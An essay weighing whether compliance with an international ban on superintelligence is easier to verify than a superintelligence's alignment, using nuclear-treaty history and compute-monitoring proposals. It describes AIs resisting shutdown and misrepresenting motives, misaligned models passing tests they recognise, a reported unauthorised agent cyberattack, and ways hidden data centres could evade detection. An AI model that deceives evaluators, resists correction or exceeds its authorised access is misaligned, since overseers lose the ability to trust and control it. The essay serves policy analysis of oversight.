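# Verifying success: observable compliance with a ban on superintelligence versus the uncertain alignment of a superintelligence

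## The two routes and the argument that one is easier to check

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying. Many researchers, including some who run those companies, think the attempt could end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. People who take the danger seriously have proposed two broad responses. One is to ban the development of superintelligence, and the other is to build it so that it stays safe. A common argument for preferring the ban is that people could see whether it was working, whereas they might learn that a supposedly safe superintelligence was dangerous only after losing the power to stop it.

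Companies make modern AI systems through automated training rather than by programming their behaviour line by line. The training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, the model's weights, until the system does well at its training tasks. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can say with any certainty why the finished system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome at least as bad as human extinction.

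A superintelligence ought to be aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour stay acceptable to humans in all the conditions it will meet, including those in which nobody has tested it. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligence it could lead to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls loss of control. In this scenario, AIs resist correction or shutdown, misrepresent their motives and seize resources on such a scale that they come to dominate the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

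Compute means both the hardware that companies use to train and run AI and the amount of calculation involved. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Most ideas for enforcing a ban start with those chips because an inspector can count them.

### Who wants a ban

A ban here means an enforced international prohibition, temporary or indefinite, on developing superintelligence. The ban route is the strategy of relying on such a ban.

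Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI, have drafted a full treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, restricts some AI research and verifies compliance with both measures. The halt would last until the world can develop superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, and they consider it the only acceptable answer to the risk. They concede that advances in AI methods would weaken their scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's best-known figures, make the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they accept that a ban needs monitoring and might ultimately require military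 force, and they cite the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as some precedent for checking compliance.

ControlAI, a nonprofit, lobbies legislators. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament in September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would require the government to seek a global ban, though bills of this kind very rarely become law. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures had signed the group's statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI also makes verification part of its case. In Canada, its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime.

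The AI Futures Project fits less neatly into this camp. The nonprofit, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of an AI race that ends badly, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 to show what it thinks governments should do. In this scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up slowly towards superintelligence instead of racing in secret. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions (AI improving AI at an accelerating pace), followed by a cautious decade spent solving alignment. So the plan follows the ban route for about ten years and then switches to the alignment route. It also contains a harsher option, Plan S, which is effectively a shutdown. In the online discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project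 author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A."

A toy example in Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shows why all these groups care so much about checking. Suppose a country believes that extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, rushing looks better than losing the race. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so holding back can easily be the better choice for purely selfish reasons. On these numbers, the right move depends on what the other side is doing, and with a ban that both sides can verify, each could find out. Carlsmith warns that real leaders may hold false beliefs about the odds, or may simply want to race, and inspectors can't do much about that.

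### Who relies on alignment

The alignment route is to build an aligned superintelligence. The main laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI) are taking this route, though in 2026 their leaders started to say publicly that they are moving too fast.

The fullest statement is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building it too quickly would be reckless. He wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can catch up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he was alarmed by AI's growing role in developing more advanced AI and by an unauthorised cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He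 proposed independent evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible.

This is still the alignment route. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei is not calling for a moratorium. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him on pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. It reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese state newspaper attacked the idea as a way to hold China back.

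Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), comes closer to the question of checking. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong." He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Either way, two of the three conditions assume that somebody can tell a misaligned model from an aligned one, so the alignment route also depends on verification, and it needs a harder kind than a ban does.

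Many people want some of both. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks humanity should try hard to gain the ability to halt AI development when safety requires it. Some advocates of restraint would also more or less give up on technical safety research, which he rejects.

### The argument

Verification means gathering evidence that separates success from failure well enough, and early enough, to act on. With that word in hand the argument for the ban route goes like this:

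1. Outsiders can observe whether states and companies are complying with a ban.
2. Nobody may be able to know whether a superintelligence is aligned until its failure is irreversible.
3. A success that nobody can verify deserves a lower estimate than one that somebody can.
4. So the ban route gains in the comparison between the two.

Whether outsiders can observe compliance depends on facts about chips, power supplies and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think checking is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Compute serves as a proxy because no instrument measures "superintelligence." The British bill, for instance, defines its target by the system's capability to subvert or displace human authorities, which an inspector cannot determine by examining a building. The main objection, which a commenter raised as soon as *AI 2040*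 appeared, is that researchers may discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware.

Whether anyone could know in advance that a superintelligence is aligned is mostly a theoretical question, because people would have to infer how it would behave in conditions they cannot safely test beforehand, such as when it is powerful enough to get away with anything. Experiments on current models can inform the answer, but those models are not superintelligent. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. The main objection, which Amodei's essays suggest but do not quite state, is that developers who learn to look inside their models could catch misalignment in weaker systems while they can still hold back the stronger ones.

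The claim that success deserves a lower estimate when nobody can verify it belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. No inspection or laboratory result could establish it. Someone who accepts the claim applies a discount to unverifiable success, lowering its estimated probability or value. The main objection is that a superintelligence would be aligned or misaligned regardless of what anyone could prove about it, so the difficulty of checking does not in itself make alignment less likely.

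The conclusion follows only if the two routes are otherwise equal. The main objection comes from Carlsmith's doubts. An international restraint that inspectors could fully verify might still concentrate power dangerously or give authoritarian regimes an advantage.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, supports the factual half of this argument. The Board's members are independent scientists, and the brief carries a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the UN's. They wrote that many properties of the most advanced models "are difficult to verify directly, even by their own developers." Interpretability techniques, which are used to understand a model's inner workings, cannot currently prove anything reliable about those workings to another party.

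The Board considered compute one of the most promising things to verify, for five reasons. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Big clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Governments can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can measure compute in agreed units. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

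This is decent support for both factual premises, although the Board was asking how states and companies could prove claims about their AI to one another, not how to verify a ban. Its list of things that parties can verify now or soon includes how much compute an operator has and roughly where it is. The list also includes whether a developer followed its safety-testing protocol, which is part of the alignment route. An auditor could confirm that a laboratory ran every test it had promised without learning whether the model was aligned, or that every declared data centre obeyed the rules without learning of an undeclared one. On both routes, open conduct is fairly easy to check, but whatever a person or an AI system is hiding is hard to check.

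The Board also acknowledged the limits of monitoring compute. Rivals who distrust each other would need hardware that can detect tampering. Smugglers can divert chips, and developers can rent capacity in another country. Expert estimates for building verification devices into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For models, the Board described the state of interpretability at the time of writing. The argument needs something closer to the claim that nobody will ever be able to verify alignment, which the Board did not make.

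### Success differs between the routes

Suppose both routes worked. They would still not deliver the same thing, and Carlsmith's vocabulary is the clearest way to see this. He starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding loss of control. Benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases or speeding up science. Anyone who misses Safety has failed. But there are several ways of not failing:

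- *Avoiding* the alignment problem means not building superintelligent agents at all.
- *Handling* it means building them and staying safe, but without becoming able to draw safely on their main abilities. Perhaps people can trust them only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment.
- *Solving* it means building them, staying safe, gaining the benefits, and being able to draw safely on those main abilities.

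A successful ban is a case of avoiding. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and Safety with Benefits "victory." A ban could still end in victory if the benefits came another way, such as from AIs only somewhat better than humans or from enhanced human minds, but he grants that these paths might be slower or more expensive. Successful alignment, in the full sense, is victory more or less by definition. So someone who says a ban is more likely to succeed may be comparing a good chance of a modest result with a smaller chance of a much better one. Carlsmith would accept costly non-failure if necessary, but how much to give up for it is a question of values that evidence about verifiability can't settle.

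His standard for solving the problem also does not require an AI's motives to be perfect, or the same methods to keep working for ever more powerful systems. This matters for the claim that alignment is unknowable, because it is usually easier to find evidence that a system will not go rogue in its intended uses than evidence that its values are exactly right.

Neither kind of success is final. By Carlsmith's definitions, humanity is avoiding the alignment problem today because nobody has built a superintelligence, but he doubts that this will last much longer. A laboratory could also solve the problem in his sense too late, after a more careless competitor had already let a rogue AI loose. The proposed bans are also temporary. The AI Futures Project plans to have a superintelligence in 2040, and Scher and colleagues would lift their halt once there was enough trust in alignment research.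 Under both plans, somebody eventually has to judge whether a superintelligence is aligned.

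## What it means to verify success

People who say that a ban is easier to verify than alignment could have any of four questions in mind:

- Is the success real, whatever anyone believes about it?
- How strong is the evidence for it?
- Does the evidence come in time to act on?
- If the evidence reveals a failure, can anyone put it right?

Whether a policy succeeds is a separate question from whether anyone can verify its success. A ban could hold while nobody was inspecting, and a system could be aligned even if nobody had a reliable test for alignment. Good early evidence of a violation also may not be enough to stop it, as happened in North Korea. In its first inspections there, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms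 Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, this discovery led to years of diplomacy, but North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Ifft, in a working paper on arms control, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

Paul Nitze negotiated a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, he considered verification effective if one side could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

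This standard is easier to meet for nuclear weapons than for superintelligence because it covers only "militarily significant" violations. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a proposal to end the production of bomb material. Its backers would have accepted monitoring that might miss secret production equal to 1% of the American stockpile every year. That is enough for at least 1,000 weapons, but it arguably changes little when both sides already have tens of thousands. A few hundred smuggled chips may not matter to a ban on superintelligence either, but a single covert project (AI development hidden from inspectors) that reaches superintelligence could be enough to cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

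### Catching a failure and certifying a success

One secret data centre would show that somebody was breaking a ban, and one attempt to seize power would show that an AI system was misaligned. But no single observation could show that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, or that a particular system will never turn harmful. Daley (2026), writing about limits on AI in *Proving the Negative*, says "We will not prove the negative." Inspectors can visit only so many sites and engineers can run only so many tests, while the full claims cover every place and situation, including future ones. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes an on-site inspection as essentially a snapshot of one time and place.

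American officials argued in the 1980s over what verification should establish. Earlier administrations had asked for "adequate" verification, but the Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification. On one account, that meant a positive assessment that the other side was keeping the agreement, rather than just a report that nobody had detected important violations. SIPRI concluded that under either standard, some ambiguity would always remain and governments would still have to decide how much to tolerate.

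In practice, inspectors verify a narrower claim that they can check again later. The IAEA reports on a country's nuclear activities in a given year, not on whether it will ever build a bomb, and it can't always reach a conclusion even about that year. According to Baker, 132 states had accepted the agency's strongest set of safeguards in 2021, and for 60 of them it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear material or activities. For states that have accepted only the older, weaker set, it doesn't report that secret facilities are absent.

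A ban is fairly well suited to narrow, repeated checks, since inspectors can look each quarter for large illegal training runs. Developers can also narrow a claim about alignment, for example to one model doing one kind of work under supervision. But anyone who gives a superintelligence real power is relying on the broad claim that it is aligned, and if that claim is false, they may not be able to check again. Inspectors who miss the one covert project that succeeds in building a superintelligence may not be able to check again either.

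### What a clean result is worth

Without proof, the question becomes how much a clean result should raise anyone's confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, answers it. In its odds form, with S for success, F for failure and E for the evidence:

P(S given E) / P(F given E) = [P(S) / P(F)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given F)]

The odds of success after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as likely the evidence is under success as under failure. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind, however impressive the evidence looks.

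If 20% of states would break a ban and inspectors catch 90% of the cheats, then out of 1,000 states, 200 cheat, and the inspectors catch 180 and miss 20. Assuming no false alarms, all 800 honest states get clean results. That makes 820 clean results, 20 of which belong to cheats, so a state with a clean result has about a 2.4% chance of cheating. A clean result raises the odds of compliance from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 10.

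Suppose developers test 1,000 AI systems, half of them aligned, and 95% of the aligned systems pass. If 90% of the misaligned systems also pass, then 475 aligned and 450 misaligned systems pass, and a pass raises confidence that a system is aligned only from 50% to about 51%. If the developers improve the test so that only 10% of misaligned systems pass, the passes come from 475 aligned and 50 misaligned systems, and confidence rises to about 90%. The whole gain comes from reducing false passes, which are results that declare a misaligned system aligned or a cheating state compliant. The public therefore learns very little from a laboratory's announcement of a pass until someone estimates how often a misaligned system would also pass.

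These numbers are invented, and they favor the ban. If inspectors caught only 10% of cheats, a clean result would lower the chance of cheating from 20% to about 18%, which is almost as useless as the bad alignment test. False alarms also matter. If the inspectors who catch 90% of cheats also wrongly accused 10% of honest states, nearly a third of their accusations would be false.

Repeating a test helps less than it seems to. Ten tests that each let through half of the misaligned systems would together let through about one in a thousand if their errors were independent. If all ten missed the same systems, passing all of them would be no stronger evidence of alignment than passing one.

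States also react to the chance of being caught. SIPRI notes that some analysts wanted a 90% chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while others thought 30% would be enough to deter a potential cheat. Either could be right, depending on how strongly the risk of exposure deters cheating. With 30% detection and 20% of states cheating, a clean result leaves about a 15% chance that a state is cheating. If the risk of exposure cuts the share of cheats to 5%, that chance falls below 4%. Deterrence doesn't make AI tests more reliable as easily. A state that behaves because it fears inspectors is complying with the ban, but a misaligned system that behaves because it recognises a test is still misaligned, so the test has produced a false pass.

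### Earthquakes and the 1963 test ban

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Experts on both sides agreed that they could readily detect explosions in the atmosphere or the ocean. Deep underground explosions were harder to detect because the only signals to reach distant instruments were seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

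*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), on monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had data from one underground nuclear explosion. They accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes: an explosion first pushes the ground up at every station, while an earthquake first pulls it down at some of them. On that basis they recommended a network of about 170 stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

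Within months, the American delegation said that new tests put the figure nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, theorised that a cheat could shrink a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic.

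Some of the doubts were justified. In December 1961 the United States exploded a nuclear device 350 metres underground in New Mexico, but the seismic data indicated a depth of about 130 kilometres. Under the inspection rules that the Soviet side had proposed, the explosion would have counted as an earthquake.

Washington proposed sending inspectors to suspicious sites, which Moscow regarded as spying. The Americans first asked for about 20 visits a year. By February 1963 they had come down to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviets would accept two or three. Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either number. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, took a similar view. He wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that his side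 had considered falling back to five or six, and that domestic politics might prevent Khrushchev from going above three.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground explosions as well as the American government had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the seismic network proposed in Geneva. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have made their monitoring about ten times better.

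People who call something unverifiable may be describing the limits of current instruments and how much doubt they will tolerate. That is a reason for caution about calling alignment permanently unverifiable. But seismologists improved their methods for detecting nuclear tests by studying hundreds of real explosions, and nobody can safely build superintelligences to practice verifying alignment.

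The talks also showed that a visible halt can reveal little about preparations to resume. Both superpowers stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with its largest series yet, and an American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. A ban that limited training runs but not research would have the same weakness, because outsiders couldn't see one side getting ready to start again.

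### Two secret programmes

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided the dispute over inspectors by leaving inspections out of the treaty. Britain's draft had banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to testimony to Congress published as the US House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls this programme the largest and most sophisticated ever and says it continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s.

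Outsiders could see the Soviet Union's laboratories and pharmaceutical plants, but all advanced countries have those. A Soviet factory that looked innocent was weak evidence of innocence, because it would have looked much the same whether or not it was. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places AI data centres in between, because they are big and use a lot of power, but the same cluster can do both permitted and forbidden work.

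Without verification, countries could also wrongly suspect each other of cheating. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade researching the programme, found that Soviet officials seem to have expanded production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States was complying with this part of the agreement but had no way to prove it. Under a ban on superintelligence, a country that has stopped development needs some way to show its rivals that it has.

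Iraq did have inspectors. Under the safeguards of the time, states declared their nuclear material and the IAEA checked the accounts by counting, weighing, sampling and filming. For the most sensitive material, it aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. According to Baker, no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards.

Iraq built secret facilities instead, some of them in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. The 90–95% figure applied to declared material and provided almost no information about the rest of the country. More inspections of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because they too would have covered only declared material. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after a coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the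 agency failed to notice under these rules.

The gap existed from the start. Experts quoted by Baker say, mostly without much evidence, that the original negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret sites, thought most states couldn't manage a whole secret fuel cycle, and believed governments would never let inspectors roam their countries. The negotiators also had no good methods for finding hidden facilities.

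After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and the IAEA can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material. They still need to know where to look, which Baker says depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Specialists came to distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces this distinction to Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. Iraq's declared accounts could be entirely correct and still leave out the weapons programme. A developer's test report can be incomplete in the same way if the tests never cover the conditions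 in which a system would become harmful.

### Why South Africa was different

In September 1991 South Africa accepted full safeguards, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's list of nuclear sites and material was complete. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes the work. Inspectors compared old operating records with the accounts, analysed the material and asked for access to closed plants. They had been working for 16 months when President de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear devices and later destroyed its capability. The agency then added weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include the former weapons programme.

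The inspectors could see buildings, records and the remaining nuclear material. They could not count bombs that no longer existed or read the weapon drawings, which South Africa said it had destroyed along with the software. The inspections succeeded because the government wanted them to. It invited the inspectors to all the sites of the old programme, as Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) notes. Iraq had never offered comparable openness. Such openness is a relatively small burden for an honest state and a great risk for a cheating one, so it is strong evidence that the state is complying.

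A government that had stopped its AI projects could reassure its rivals in much the same way. A laboratory trying to align a superintelligence could also let inspectors in, and they would learn a good deal about how the laboratory works. But they would have to worry about the system as well as the laboratory, because the staff could be honest, hand over every record and still be wrong about their own system.

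### What carries over to AI

Baker draws fairly optimistic lessons for AI from the nuclear record. He looks at agreements that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures. He argues that if governments prepare properly, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training should be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. States have disclosed far more sensitive things than the locations of data centres, including the locations of nuclear weapons bases, which the two superpowers shared with each other.

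He asks for two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what AI chips have been doing without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also have to set up an initial verification system, with gaps, that they could quickly strengthen once there was political will. He recommends starting this way because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

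"No known failures" is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the Additional Protocol has hardly been tested. In the one serious case that Baker knows of, Iran, inspectors did find traces of undeclared activity at three sites, but so few attempts give little evidence about the detection rate. He also grants that the public would never hear of a secret that a state kept well enough. He doubts that there are many, partly because nuclear weapons bring deterrence and prestige only if other countries know about them. That reasoning may not apply to superintelligence, since a government might gain more by using it secretly.

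AI chips are also harder to monitor than uranium and plutonium because they are neither rare nor radioactive. But even nuclear monitoring relies on a proxy. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that governments watch for the production of bomb material because a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. A ban on superintelligence would likewise rely on compute as a proxy.

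Better monitoring may also make a deal harder to reach. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, its rival grows more doubtful and demands more access, and the demand makes the first state more afraid. AI can speed up this loop because analysis used to detect an illegal training run can also reveal a competitor's research schedule.

My biggest worry about the analogy is that the nuclear systems became so good by being fixed after failures. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has improved in bursts, each after a crisis. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme, the world survived, and governments fixed the rules. A missed superintelligence might not leave anyone that chance, whether inspectors had overlooked a covert project or developers had trusted a test that wrongly passed a misaligned model. Either way, people would have to learn from smaller failures,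 such as an illegal training run that inspectors stop halfway, or a misaligned model too weak to do lasting damage.

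## How compliance with a ban would be observed, and what could escape notice

Inspectors can't measure superintelligence itself, so most proposals for a ban would have them count chips and the calculations used in training. Calculations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

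The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors the training code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. They could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because between 50 and 100 of them had already passed the main limit by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public.

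The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited training compute instead. They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the leading models of August 2025, to leave some room for better methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including this draft. Only three of the others specify a limit, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. A lower limit is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it also bans much smaller projects, which are the hardest to find.

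The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it and keep it in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and people measure the computing power of other chips and data centres in H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to break this rule by accident.

### Following a chip

Under the treaty, inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly into servers, along with the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. This is feasible because so few companies can do the work. TSMC dominates chip production, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

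An owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise report it broken and then repair it somewhere else.

Existing chips would take more work to track. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Officials could compare the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even against secret government programmes, because these probably bought their chips from sellers who kept records.

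Once a chip is in a declared facility, inspectors have to find out what it is doing. Running a finished model (inference) would stay legal, while most large training runs would not. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so an operator who connects them with slow cables can run models but can't practically train large ones. Cameras would show whether anyone had changed the cables, and meters would record power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare the jobs they had run, and inspectors could re-run some of them to check the declarations. Re-running can't reveal a job that the operator never declared, but the meters might, because the chips would have used more power than the declared work explains.

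Chips that report on their own activity would make inspection less intrusive. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop versions that a competent state would struggle to defeat. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this last resort as the main reason declared sites are manageable, because inspectors can at least confirm that the power is off. Frequent shutdowns would be expensive, though, because the owner would lose the chips' legal uses too.

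Governments may also refuse to open their military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners at these sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that some states may not let anyone track these chips at all. In that case, even a government that complied with the ban would have trouble proving it.

The treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its founding members would be the United States and China. As drafted, the treaty would apparently let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and each country would also have its own intelligence services, but the veto power is an odd weakness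 in a treaty meant mainly to reassure these two countries about each other.

### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. As the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden chips to break down first. They expect the monitoring of declared and new chips to hold up fairly well, because inspectors know where to start.

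A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove as much heat. The chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers next to such a small building would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or a supermarket. With 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

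The evidence on satellites comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between those two sizes, so the test provides very little evidence about sites of, say, 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one open analysis. They add that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

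Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check individually. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. This approach would not work for sites that draw only 100 kW, because the United States alone has millions of similar customers. A state could also avoid the records by generating its own power off the grid.

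Another approach is to count chips and trace their owners. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a cheat would need far fewer chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

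All these methods work less well against deliberate concealment. If a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult to hide 100,000. They concede that they know too little about concealment to be precise. One unusual possibility is building data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy these would be to detect, or knew whether states could build them on the scale that frontier training needs.

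The usual proposal for finding a data centre that satellites can't recognise is to rely on whistleblowers, and it is probably the best one. A large data centre needs researchers, builders, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, any of whom could report it, and the draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum. Nobody knows how well this would work in a country where the state picks the staff for their loyalty and imprisons people who leak.

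### What a hidden site could achieve

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a training run uses 40% of this capacity. A site with 1,000 chips would then perform 1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4×10^17 FLOP per second. To reach the treaty's limit it would need:

10^24 / (4×10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site that satellites would probably miss could break the main rule within a month. Scher and colleagues estimate 11.7 days for the same site because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

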